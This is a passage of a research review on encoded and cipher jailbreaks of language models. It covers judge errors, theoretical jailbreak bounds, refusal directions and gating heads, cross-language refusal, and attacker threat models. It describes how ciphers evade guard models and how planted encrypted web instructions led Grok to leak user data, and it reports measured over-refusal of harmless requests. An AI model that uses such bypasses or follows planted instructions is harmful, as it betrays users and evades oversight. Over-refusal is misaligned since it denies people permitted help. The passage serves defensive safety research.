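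The differences don't measure refusal cleanly, because small decoding errors also affect them, as they did for Claude with the reversed alphabet. With the Caesar cipher, GPT-4o mini's exact matches fell from 58% for harmless texts to 30% for harmful instructions, but the average character-by-character similarity between its output and the original barely changed (0.93 and 0.92). The harmful answers were also short openings with little dangerous detail, so a model could decode many of them without helping anyone cause harm. The distinction between the two kinds of safety is still useful for newer models, but testing it requires fuller answers and a separate count of refusals.

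### Judges that misclassify replies

Models often copy encoded text back, which is neither a refusal nor a helpful reply. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* used a language model as a judge and instructed it to count these echoes, along with irrelevant replies, as refusals. When the researchers gave the judge encoded text alone in place of a reply, it labelled all 1,500 examples as refusals. Two other models then relabelled a sample of 200 real replies. By their estimates, 63% and 49% of the replies the judge had labelled as refusals were echoes or irrelevant.

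In many of these "refusals", the model didn't decline anything, which changes what the paper's title can mean. The researchers recalculated every harm gap without the echoes and discarded results that changed too much. The lookalike results changed little enough to keep, so echoes don't explain why the gap vanished. But the recalculation still included other irrelevant replies, so some of what looks like blanket refusal may be a general failure to answer.

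*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) also reports that encoded prompts frequently led models to repeat or restate the request. The researchers rewrote their judges' instructions to handle such replies, so their absolute rates are no longer strictly comparable with published ones.

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) shows how much refusal counts can depend on the judge. Eight language models labelled the same replies from Qwen2.5-7B to 100 encoded harmful requests as "refuse", "evasive", "comply" or "gibberish". The number labelled "refuse" ranged from 0 to 51. The judges agreed much more closely that few replies were harmful, with between 0 and 8 labelled "comply". They differed over refusals because no label fitted a garbled attempt at decoding.

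Qwen2.5-7B also appears in the lookalike experiment, with a refusal rate of 91%, whereas Bin Safi's reference judge found one refusal in 100. The comparison is loose because the encodings, prompts and definitions of refusal differed. The lookalike study counted an echo as a refusal, while Bin Safi counted only explicit refusals.

Harm judges both overcount and undercount jailbreaks. The Northeastern researchers found that their yes-or-no harm judge reported a jailbreak in 61% to 70% of replies to harmless plaintext requests, so they published no attack success rates. Small judges in Bin Safi's study undercounted jailbreaks of several kinds. In one set of 900 replies, Llama-3.1-8B found no cases of compliance, while the reference judge found 128. The two judges still agreed on 78% of the replies because most were plain refusals.

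Comparisons between conditions are more robust than absolute rates. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026), four judges rescored the same stored replies to requests written as program code. All four found that the defence under test reduced successful attacks, but the attack success rates they reported differed by a factor of two to four. They disagreed over code that had the structure of an attack without the harmful part.

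The most pessimistic audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), found that four specialised safety judges were right only slightly more than half the time on replies that people had also labelled. The sample included only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals and made the task harder than usual. A better set-up can do well on a broader sample. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a panel of three automated evaluators agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 jailbreak attempts, but the panel missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology, where a miss can matter a great deal.

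Searching for stock phrases can overcount or undercount refusals, and these errors are easy to see in newer models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a refusal rate for GPT-5 mini of 32.8% by phrase search but 20.9% by a judge, because the model often apologised and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which tends to refuse in a conversational tone, the phrase search found 7.0% and the judge 11.5%.

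The same paper distinguishes refusals by a commercial service's filter from refusals by the model itself. On one set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, the filter blocked 17.4% before Opus 5 could finish an answer, and the model refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal. A single refusal rate for encoded requests would likewise combine filter blocks with model refusals.

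### What to report

Published tests have rarely included harmless encoded requests. The Northeastern researchers checked eleven papers on attacks that transform the input and two benchmarks for over-refusal. Only one, by Handa and colleagues, reported how often models wrongly treated harmless encoded requests as unsafe, and its highest rate was 40%. The survey drew on one curated collection of papers, so there may be other exceptions. Li and colleagues, for instance, use harmless counterparts for a similar purpose when they compare ability and safety.

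Bin Safi proposes eight disclosures for any jailbreak rate, most of them about the judge. Combined with the controls above, they suggest this minimum for a test of encoded requests:

- Refusal rates for harmful requests and matched harmless ones, in plaintext, with the template only, and encoded.
- The share of texts the model can decode, measured on both sets.
- The number of replies of each kind, including echoes and garbled decodings, with the compliance rate beside the refusal rate.
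- The judge's exact version and instructions, how often it contradicts itself, and any check against human labels.
- The source of the requests and how the testers selected them.
- For a commercial service, whether a filter or the model refused, where the tester can tell.

Most of this takes little extra work. The template-only condition requires one more reply per request, and counting the labels requires no new replies.

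The evidence for the harm gap is still narrow. It comes from four open models of modest size, and only the lookalike encoding worked on all of them. With 100 requests per condition, differences below about 15 points are hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers also chose their encodings and set their thresholds using the same 200 requests that produced the results, so the findings need to be tested on new requests.

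The researchers' screening may even exaggerate the problem, because the check for echoes tended to reject encodings with larger harm gaps, where a model still tells harmful requests from harmless ones. They disclose this bias but could not correct it without readmitting unreliable measurements. They make no claim about frontier models, which can read many more encodings and often run behind separate filters.

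## Why safety training covers less than the model can read

The usual explanation for under-generalisation is that a model learns to refuse harmful requests only in roughly the forms used in its safety training, but learns to read many more forms during pretraining.

Outsiders can't check this for commercial models because their safety data are private. An invented script avoids the problem, since neither stage of the original training can have included it. When Li and colleagues taught Llama3-8B such a script, training on English refusal examples left the model almost as unsafe in the script as before, while training on the same examples written in the script removed most of the unsafe answers. The two sets of examples differed only in form, so this is good evidence for the coverage explanation, at least in one small model. The training curves also fit that explanation. In a representative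 run, as Llama3-8B learned the script, its scores on ordinary tasks in the script climbed from near zero towards their English level. Its unsafe answers in the script rose sharply before levelling off, while those in English stayed rare.

Gaps in training coverage can't be the whole explanation, though, because some of what fine-tuning teaches does carry over to new input forms, such as fluent replies to unusual token splits and refusals in some language games that the training left out. It is still unclear why refusal in particular tends not to carry over.

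### A statistical argument about jailbreaks

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) tried to show mathematically why safety training leaves models open to attack. They divide every prompt into a concept, which is its subject matter, and a query, which is the wording around it. In one of their examples, the concept is "tutorial on making a cake" and the query is "Tell me how to". They also treat a model's output as a choice among complete answers rather than among single tokens.

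The argument rests on four main assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query only makes some of them more or less likely.
- The training text contains only some of the prompts that make sense, but the model gives meaningful answers to the others as well.
- Safety training makes harmful answers less likely without removing them from the model's repertoire.
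- An attacker can change the query but not the concept, and can shift the model's answer probabilities towards harm by up to a fixed distance, ε.

Their first theorem concerns pretraining. It limits a model's average error on harmful prompts of the kind found in the training text:

error on harmful prompts ≤ (training error + ϱ) / α

ϱ = √[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Error here is the distance between the model's answer probabilities and those in the world. It ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. α is the share of training prompts with a harmful concept, and n is the number of training prompts. KL(ρ‖π) measures how far training moved the model from its starting point. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

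Suppose the training error and ϱ add up to 0.001. If 1% of the prompts are harmful, the error on them is at most 0.1, so the model imitates harmful text well. If only 0.05% are harmful, the limit is 2, which has no effect because the error can't exceed 1. By the theorem, then, a well-trained model will reproduce harmful material if its training text contains enough of it. This is unsurprising, but it explains why safety training has harmful output to suppress.

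The second theorem is about jailbreaks. Su and colleagues call an output harmful if the harmful answers have a combined probability of at least p. They set p very low, because an attacker can keep asking. At p = 1%, about 100 attempts would produce one harmful answer. For a given harmful concept, an attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − γ_s × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(N − 1)))

N is the number of possible answers, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number a grows with the number of harmful answers. The term 1 − Φ(…) is an upper limit on the share of the output space that is both safe and out of the attacker's reach. γ_s measures how strongly training concentrates models in that safe region, compared with spreading them evenly over the whole space.

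If the safe region is at most 0.1% of the space and γ_s is 100, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least 90%. But if γ_s is 1,000, the lower bound is zero, which guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues call the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but it holds only if safety training has not achieved its aim of concentrating the model in an extremely safe region. They argue that this is hard to do in practice because people can write harmful answers in so many ways that no set of safe examples can match them. That is plausible, but they don't measure γ_s for any real model.

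Su and colleagues mention ciphers as an example of a jailbreak, but a cipher also rewrites the words that express the concept. The theorem covers encodings only if the encoded words still count as the same concept and the model still gives meaningful answers, which in effect assumes that the model can read the encoding. The theorem also treats Base64 and role-play alike, as ways of shifting answer probabilities, so it can't explain why Claude v1.3 resisted one much better than the other.

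### Shallow changes to behaviour

The assumption that harmful answers survive safety training has some support from the training method itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the final step usually minimises

L = −E[r(x, e)] + β × KL(p_new(x) ‖ p_old(x))

Here r(x, e) is the reward for answer e to prompt x. The KL term penalises the new model for differing from the model that training started with, and β sets the size of the penalty. Developers include the penalty so that the model stays useful and doesn't give the same stock reply every time.

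The best solution to this trade-off multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A low reward can make an answer very rare but can't reduce its probability to zero. For instance, if a refusal and a harmful answer start equally likely and the refusal's reward is 7β higher, the harmful answer becomes about 1,100 times less likely than the refusal. A different input may make the harmful answer likely again.

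Su and colleagues tested a version that compares the new model with safer old behaviour on harmful prompts. It lowered the average success rate over plain requests and ten kinds of attack on HarmBench from 42% to 37%. This modestly supports the explanation, but the attacks did not include ciphers.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety training mainly changes the beginning of a reply. Li and colleagues consider their own results consistent with the broader view that safety training adjusts surface patterns more than the model's internal structure. That could produce under-generalisation. If a model has mostly learned to refuse by opening with words such as "I'm sorry", those words may never become likely when it replies in an unfamiliar script.

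One of Li and colleagues' own results fits a strict version of this idea less well. When they had models restate the encoded request in English before answering, unsafe answers fell sharply, so the models apparently could still refuse after a full sentence of ordinary text. But the models had learned to treat the restatement as a preamble, so they may have treated what followed as the start of a new response. Nobody has compared the two explanations directly on encoded text. Even if shallow training explains why refusals are easy to disturb in general, it may not explain why a particular encoding disturbs them, so researchers have looked inside the models for an explanation.

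### The refusal direction

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents the token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer adds to them. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that correspond to something meaningful.

To find a refusal direction, they run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

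v = mean activations (harmful) − mean activations (harmless)

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compute this difference at every layer and keep the direction that works best. Ifebi and colleagues subtract the average for requests that the model answered from the average for requests it refused, then divide by the length of the result:

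r = v / ‖v‖

The strength of the refusal signal for a new request with activations h is the projection r · h, found by multiplying the matching entries of r and h and adding the products. In a simplified account of refusal, the model refuses when the projection exceeds a threshold.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers illustrates this. If the harmful requests average (5, 6) and the harmless ones (2, 2), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful request then scores 7.8 and the average harmless one 2.8. Suppose the model refuses requests that score above 5. A harmful request in an unfamiliar form that lands at (3, 3) scores 4.2. That is well above the harmless average, so the score still partly reflects the harm, but it is below the threshold and the model answers.

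Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a direction affects behaviour. Removing it from a model's activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, as Ifebi and colleagues recount. Wollschläger and colleagues later found that several related directions can control refusal, so describing refusal as controlled by a single direction is a simplification.

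### Recognising harm and refusing it

To refuse a harmful request, a model must at least detect that the request is harmful and turn that detection into a refusal. The difference-of-means formula mixes these two steps, because in ordinary text harmful requests are also the ones that models refuse.

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal in 2025. Ifebi and colleagues describe how they found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal in the tokens that follow. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, so the model complied with requests it still represented internally as harmful.

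Yeo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method, sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They studied seven categories of harm in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama mattered for refusal in every category. Other features were specific to particular categories and seemed to represent the harmful subject itself.

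They then suppressed the harm features and measured the effect on the refusal features. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features:

| Model | Reduction in refusal features, harm features suppressed | Reduction, random features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 19% |

The probability that the reply starts with "I", as in "I cannot help", also fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random features. Harm features therefore help cause refusal, at least in ordinary text.

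Under-generalisation could then arise in two places. An encoding might prevent the model from detecting that a request is harmful, or the model might detect the harm without that information reaching the part that produces refusals. More refusal examples in English would do little about either problem, but an engineer would need to know which one was present to fix it.

### A timing account

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the connection between recognising sensitive content and refusing it. He studied attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, in three small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads.

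In an intermediate layer of each model, he found a head that he calls the gate, and in later layers he found several heads that strengthen the refusal signal. When he switched off the gate, most of the later heads he tested contributed less (five of six in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma).

This head has less control than the name "gate" suggests. In a test with human raters, Phi refused 33 of 33 harmful requests normally and 32 of 33 when only the gate was weakened. Refusals fell to 8 of 33 only after an intervention on ten heads in several layers. Frank therefore describes the gate as a trigger in a process spread over many parts of the model.

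He then taught the models a letter-substitution cipher through examples in the prompt and measured a detection score. This score is how far the activations point in a direction that separates sensitive text from ordinary text.

| Model | Subject of the requests | Peak detection score, plaintext → cipher | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese political topics | 142.3 → 48.5 | 66% |
| Phi-4-mini | Harmful activities | 37.1 → 4.3 | 88% |
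| Gemma-2-2B | Harmful activities | 97.6 → 28.9 | 70% |

The gate's influence on the internal refusal signal also fell, by about 99% in Phi and Gemma and 70% in Qwen on one measure.

Frank's layer-by-layer results suggest an explanation based on timing. For Qwen in plaintext, it goes like this:

1. By layers 15 and 16, the model's activations distinguish sensitive content from ordinary content.
2. The gate, at layer 17, responds to this signal. It can use only what earlier layers have computed.
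3. Heads at layers 22 and 23 strengthen the resulting signal, and later layers turn it into a refusal.

Under the cipher, the detection score at the gate's layer is similar to the score for harmless text. In a test with only eight prompts, the score at layer 17 averaged 5.1 for encoded sensitive requests and 7.3 for harmless plaintext. By layer 35, the encoded requests scored 47.6, or 29% of the plaintext score. In Phi, whose gate is at layer 13, the score rose above the harmless level only in layers 24 to 29. If the later rise means that the model has decoded the text, the decoding happens too late to trigger the gate.

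Although the gate runs again for every new token, layer 17 can use only what earlier layers computed for previous tokens, so it still can't use anything that first appeared at layer 30. Information from late layers can return to the start only through the text the model writes. This would explain why Li and colleagues' models became much safer when they restated the request in English. The restatement was ordinary text that passed through all the layers, including those that trigger refusals.

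To test whether the gate's missing signal matters, Frank ran the cipher requests again and inserted the activations that the gate had produced for the same requests in plaintext. Phi's refusals rose from 0 to 58 out of 120, according to an automatic classifier whose labels nobody checked by hand for this experiment. In Qwen, the same intervention produced no refusals, even with ten heads. But the classifier had found only nine refusals among Qwen's 120 plaintext replies, so there were few refusals to restore.

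### How far the timing account goes

We can't tell how much of the three percentage falls, or of the later rise, is related to sensitive content. Qwen's encoded sensitive requests scored less than half its average of 110.5 for harmless plaintext, so the cipher must lower the score for reasons unrelated to whether the model has noticed the subject. Frank compares sensitive plaintext, harmless plaintext and sensitive text in the cipher, but reports no scores for harmless text in the cipher, which we would need to measure that effect separately.

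Frank says the late signal may come from the model partly understanding the request or merely from processing a cipher, and he limits his conclusion to the one cipher he tested. The models mostly responded to encoded requests by trying to decode them or treating them as a puzzle. The study doesn't measure how well the models could do ordinary tasks in the cipher, so the failures may not meet the first condition for under-generalisation, which is that the model can work in the new form.

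Li and colleagues fill part of this gap. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B to work in their invented script, so they knew it could read the script. They tested it on harmful requests and matched harmless ones in both English and the script. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in English, then applied the same probes to the script without retraining them.

| Text tested | Layers | AUC |
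|---|---|---|
| English | 16–20 | about 99% |
| Script | 0–7 | about 50% |
| Script | 16–20 | about 80% |

AUC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. At 50%, the probe does no better than a coin toss. An AUC of 80% means that the model's middle layers still carried a good deal of information about harm, but not that the probe classified 80% of requests correctly.

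This differs from Frank's result, in which encoded text looked harmless at the gate's layer. The simplest explanation is that Llama3-8B had learned its script over thousands of training steps, while Frank's models only had examples in a prompt. The studies also used different models, scripts and measures. Both studies suggest that the harm signal is weaker in encoded text than in plaintext, but they give less support to the idea that it is completely invisible where refusal begins.

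Li and colleagues conclude that harmfulness appears "later and less distinctly" in the script. Their reported figures support "less distinctly" better than "later", because they include no English result for layers 0 to 7. If the English probes also did poorly in those layers, harmfulness might appear at about the same point in both forms.

They also used activation patching to test whether the weaker signal causes unsafe answers. While Llama3-8B processed a harmful request in the script, they replaced selected activations in its early and middle layers with those from the same request in English.

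| Harmful examples in the fine-tuning data | Unsafe answers in the script | With English activations patched in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 2% |
| A tenth | 68% | 8% |

The fine-tuned model could therefore still refuse, and with activations patched in from English text, it did so almost as it would in English. However, the result doesn't isolate timing as the cause, because the patch supplies many kinds of information about the English request, including its wording and language. Li and colleagues don't report patching in activations from a harmless English request. That comparison would have shown how much of the effect came from the request's harmfulness and how much from making the input look more like English.

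*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* also used probes of internal activations to try to explain why the harm gap shrinks under an encoding. The paper withdrew that explanation and states that the study doesn't establish why refusal stops tracking harm. Its results on lookalike letters count against the timing account, which predicts too few refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly every request in that encoding, harmful or not, so something other than a missing harm signal must have caused the refusals.

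Probes in general also need careful checking. Frank notes that probes for politically sensitive text can reach 100% accuracy whether they are trained on real or randomly shuffled labels. They differed only when he tested them on a political category they hadn't seen, where those trained on real labels scored 91% to 100% and the others fell to chance.

### Refusal across languages

Researchers can study the same question by comparing languages, without teaching a model anything new. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that a refusal direction taken from English works almost perfectly in other languages. If models share one refusal mechanism across languages, the weakness must lie in the input that mechanism receives.

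Ifebi and colleagues looked for that weakness in Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, and found two kinds of failure. In languages such as Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests well (an AUC of at least 85%), but the harm signal often fell below the level needed for refusal. In the languages with the least training text, the signal itself was weak or missing. The first kind resembles the results from Llama3-8B's script, and the second is closer to a failure of comprehension.

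They also compared the directions that mark harm in each language with those in English. The angle between identical directions is 0 degrees, while unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart. Even for languages with plenty of training text, such as Spanish and German, the angle was 40 to 65 degrees. For the lowest-resource languages, it was 85 to 90, so their harm directions were almost unrelated to the English ones.

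The average distance between harmful and harmless requests along the main refusal direction fell from 9.7 in English to 5.3 in other languages for Qwen, from 6.1 to 3.8 for Aya and from 2.8 to 0.75 for Llama. It was close to zero in the lowest-resource languages for all three models. Ifebi and colleagues chose this direction partly for how well it worked outside English, so these figures may overstate how well English refusal transfers.

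They conclude that the refusal mechanism remains intact but receives too little input. One of their own results doesn't fit this explanation, because if a stronger harm signal led to a stronger refusal signal, the two should rise and fall together across languages. They did in Qwen (correlation +0.53), but they moved in opposite directions in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68). The researchers call for more work on how universal their pattern is. They also measured existing activations without changing them, so their causal evidence is weaker than the evidence from Li and colleagues' patching.

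The main internal measurements used standard translations. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that transliteration destroys the harm signal early and that mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language, but these explanations have much less direct support.

### Translation or a shallower mapping

It remains unclear how a model answers an encoded question. It might internally translate the text into something like its representation of the English original and then answer as usual. Or it might learn a shallower mapping from the new symbols to suitable answers that is only loosely connected to the parts of the model that handle safety.

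Li and colleagues looked for evidence by switching off parts of Llama3-8B's fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning method stores its changes as separate adjustments to each layer, so they could disable some while leaving the original model intact. They tested the model on 300 ordinary tasks and counted how often it wrote out the English question correctly.

| Adjustments disabled | Tasks solved in English (%) | Tasks solved in the script (%) | Questions decoded (%) |
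|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 57 | 85 |
| Layers 0–7 | 55 | 0 | 2 |
| Layers 8–15 | 54 | 11 | 68 |
| Layers 16–23 | 55 | 24 | 70 |
| Layers 24–31 | 53 | 36 | 74 |
| All except layers 0–7 | 66 | 17 | 49 |

Decoding depended almost entirely on the early layers, while solving the tasks needed changes throughout the model. The model seems to translate the input and then solve the problem as usual, but this is uncertain because training explicitly taught it to write out harmless questions in English. It may have learned to produce the English text without forming the internal representation that English input would create.

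The probe results suggest that the model partly translates the script. A probe trained only on English could detect harm in the script, so the two forms must have something in common inside the model. But the drop from 99% to about 80% suggests that the match was incomplete. The model may recover enough of the meaning to give a useful answer while losing some of the cues that normally lead it to refuse.

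The commercial models are harder to interpret because they learned the script from their prompts and their activations aren't available. Li and colleagues decoded the replies and found that only 14% to 20% of the words also appeared in the input, so the models weren't just copying. The new words could come from either internal translation or a shallower mapping.

### From small models to large ones

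Nearly all the results on how models process encoded text internally come from models with two to eight billion parameters. Li and colleagues found the same gap between ability and safety in the behaviour of Llama3-70B and Gemma-4-31B, but they did not probe or patch either model, so the gap could have a different cause at that size.

Frank searched for possible trigger heads in nine more models with up to 72 billion weights. In one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, he also compared what individual heads contributed in plaintext and under a cipher, but he doesn't report whether the cipher weakened the detection signal there. In four pairs of related models, he compared how far through the stack of layers the best candidate was:

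| Smaller → larger model | Depth of the candidate head |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B → 9B | 50% → 90% |
| Phi-4-mini → Phi-4 | 33% → 79% |
| Qwen3, 8B → 32B | 47% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B → 72B | 89% → 99% |

If refusal begins later in larger models, they have more layers to decode a request before that point, and the timing problem could shrink or disappear. Frank doesn't draw this conclusion. The position of the best candidate depends on how he searched for it, and he didn't run the further tests on the larger models that he used to identify gates in the small ones. The largest effect of changing any single head was also smaller in the larger model of each pair, which may mean that refusal is spread over more components.

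If a model decodes a request into English while writing out intermediate steps, the English text can trigger a refusal even when the encoded request didn't, as happened when Llama3-8B restated requests. This can't happen if the model decodes the request without writing it down. Outsiders can't measure the activations of the leading commercial models, so they can't yet tell whether those models detect harm in encoded requests too late, too weakly or as clearly as in plaintext.

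## How an attacker could exploit the gap, and whether stronger models are more exposed

An encoding helps an attacker when the model can work with the encoded text but a safeguard can't. The safeguard may be the model's own learned refusals, a guard model, or a human reviewer. The possible harm depends on who supplies the text and what actions the model can take.

### Who attacks, and what they control

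| Attacker | What they control | What may miss the meaning | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who wants forbidden help | Their own messages | The model's safety behaviour, or a guard model | Instructions for a serious crime |
| An outsider who plants text | A web page, e-mail or document that an assistant will process | An input filter, or a person looking at the page | Leaked data or an unauthorised payment |
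| A customer with fine-tuning access | The training examples | Human or automatic reviewers of those examples | A model that complies with harmful requests |

MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists nine common strategies for getting forbidden help from a model, including one that covers encoding, translation and euphemism. The entry also covers altering a model's weights to remove its refusals, which anyone who holds the weights can do and which makes a special prompt unnecessary. People already share such models in public registries. Encoded requests therefore matter most for models on a company's own servers, where an attacker can only send text. A guard model may miss these requests, and so may a human reviewer at first, but anyone can later decode Base64 in a stored conversation, so the user still risks discovery.

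Planted text is a form of prompt injection. The user has done nothing wrong, and the hidden instruction may ask for something as ordinary as forwarding a message, which safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, put encrypted instructions on a web page. When a user asked the chatbot Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypted the instructions, followed them and sent the user's personal data to an outside address. Researchers believe the filters failed because they scan input as fixed text and never decrypt it. The mismatch here is between two components of a service, rather than between two stages of a model's training as in Wei and colleagues' account.

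*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) argues that even if companies stopped every prompt-based jailbreak, the models they let customers fine-tune would remain vulnerable. Encoded training data makes fine-tuning harder to police, because reviewers can't judge examples they can't read. A business that taught a model its own private notation might also unknowingly weaken the model's refusals in that notation, since Llama3-8B became much less safe in an invented script after training on harmless text alone.

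### What an encoded attack costs

An encoded request gets an attacker something useful only if the model decodes it, complies, and answers competently. If a model that can't decode a request never helps, the chance of success is

P(useful answer) = d × s × q

Here d is the share of requests the model decodes, s is the share of decoded requests it complies with, and q is the share of the resulting answers that are good enough to use. If d is 80% and s and q are each 50%, the attacker gets a useful answer 20% of the time. Attackers often want the reply encoded as well, so that a filter on the model's output can't read it. Software can easily decode the reply, but the model has to write competently in an unfamiliar form.

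Most published attack success rates combine d and s. Broomfield and colleagues separated them in tests on GPT, Claude and Llama models from 2024. Their requests replaced key words with unrelated ones, and some also asked for the reply in a Caesar cipher. Asking for an encoded reply made no notable difference to the success rate across all requests, but it nearly doubled the rate among requests that the models deciphered correctly.

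A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model deciphers 80% of the requests that ask for an ordinary reply and complies with a quarter of those, so 20% of all requests succeed. If the model deciphers only 40% of the requests that ask for an encoded reply but complies with half of those, the overall rate is still 20%. The higher compliance would raise the overall rate only once a better model deciphered more of the requests. Broomfield and colleagues expected comprehension to rise with capability and warned that this could become a safety problem.

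The doubled rate may overstate the effect. Judges have to infer from a reply whether the model understood the request, which is hard to do from a curt refusal. If they count such refusals as misunderstandings, the refusals drop out of the calculation and the success rate among the remaining requests rises. The requests that a model deciphers may also be easier or more familiar than the others. Broomfield and colleagues counted any degree of harmful engagement as a success, so their rates are weak evidence about q.

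Researchers call the loss of answer quality caused by a jailbreak the jailbreak tax. *Jailbreak-Tuning* describes an earlier evaluation of 38 jailbreaks in which only two had meaningful success while the model still performed reasonably well. If that were true of every model, poor answers would give some protection even when the model failed to refuse.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested this on five of Anthropic's own models. They put harmless multiple-choice questions, most of them about biology, through 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. They then compared the models' accuracy with their accuracy on the unmodified questions:

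relative loss = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) / accuracy without jailbreak

A model that falls from 60% to 40% correct has lost a third of its accuracy. Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five models, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost only 7.7% at its highest thinking effort. In percentage points, the losses were 20.4 and 7.1.

Part of that difference comes from the extra thinking, not just the stronger model. The researchers also worded each question ten ways and kept the best score, so an attacker who tried fewer wordings would lose more. They assume the losses would be similar on harmful questions, but they didn't test this.

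Jailbreaks still reduced performance substantially on some kinds of work. The average loss across models was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. In a preliminary experiment with a task that required the model to act over several steps, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40%. That version has little training to refuse, so the difficulty of the prompts probably caused most of the loss. Models also tended to lose more accuracy when a jailbreak added more tokens (rank correlation 0.69 overall and 0.59 among the ciphers), which puts encodings that split into many tokens at a disadvantage.

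Asking for encoded output may reduce the quality of a model's answers especially sharply. Zhu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Guo and colleagues, who found that models reasoned poorly when they had to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they could translate accurately. An attacker who accepts an unencoded answer avoids this loss, but an output filter can then read the answer.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the jailbreaks against the guard model that Anthropic runs alongside its stronger models, using 25 harmful biology prompts. Some complex ciphers got between 52% and 92% of exchanges past the guard model, but reduced the target model's accuracy by about a third. Some of those exchanges may have passed only because the target model misread the request and wrote nothing harmful. Most other jailbreaks almost never got through, but an automatically optimised string placed before the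 request got 92% to 100% of exchanges through and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. A well-resourced attacker may therefore have a better option than a cipher.

### Does capability increase exposure?

Many researchers worry that under-generalisation will get worse as models improve. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Stronger models can read more encodings.
2. Safety training does not widen at the same rate.
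3. The gap between what a model can read and what its safety training covers therefore grows.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three models and found that Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Success at decoding also correlated strongly with success on the questions (0.79). *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (ICLR 2025) reports that attacks with invented encodings affected more capable models more severely.

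The second premise is an empirical claim about what developers do, and it varies from one developer to another. In tests between April and June 2025, Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, sent ten harmful requests in Base64 to 14 models. They describe these results:

| Response to Base64 | Models |
|---|---|
| Decoded the requests and warned about harmful content | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
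| Refused directly | o3-mini |
| Sometimes failed to decode, with harmless replies | o4-mini |
| Gave harmful answers to some requests | GPT-4.1, ChatGPT-4o |
| Failed to block most requests | Grok 3 |
| Could not decode the requests | Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 were all leading models of their time and could read Base64, but they differed widely in how safely they responded to requests written in it. The small open models avoided harmful answers only because they couldn't read the requests. Ten requests per model are enough to show that these different outcomes occur, but too few to measure their rates with any precision. The study's 46% average success rate for Base64 is particularly misleading because Nguyen and colleagues counted unrelated and unclear replies as successful attacks.

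Safety training may even cover some encodings more thoroughly than pretraining does. Broomfield and colleagues suggest this may explain the over-refusal in their image tests, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests presented in an unusual visual form. They had no access to the training data, so this is a guess, but it contradicts the second premise.

Their text results also include a case in which the most capable model was the safest. When they asked for replies in a Caesar cipher, single-message attacks succeeded 40% of the time on Claude 3 Haiku, 26% on the stronger Claude 3 Sonnet and 10% on Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the three. When they spread the same requests over several messages, the rates were 27%, 40% and 21%. Opus was still the safest, but Sonnet was now more vulnerable than Haiku.

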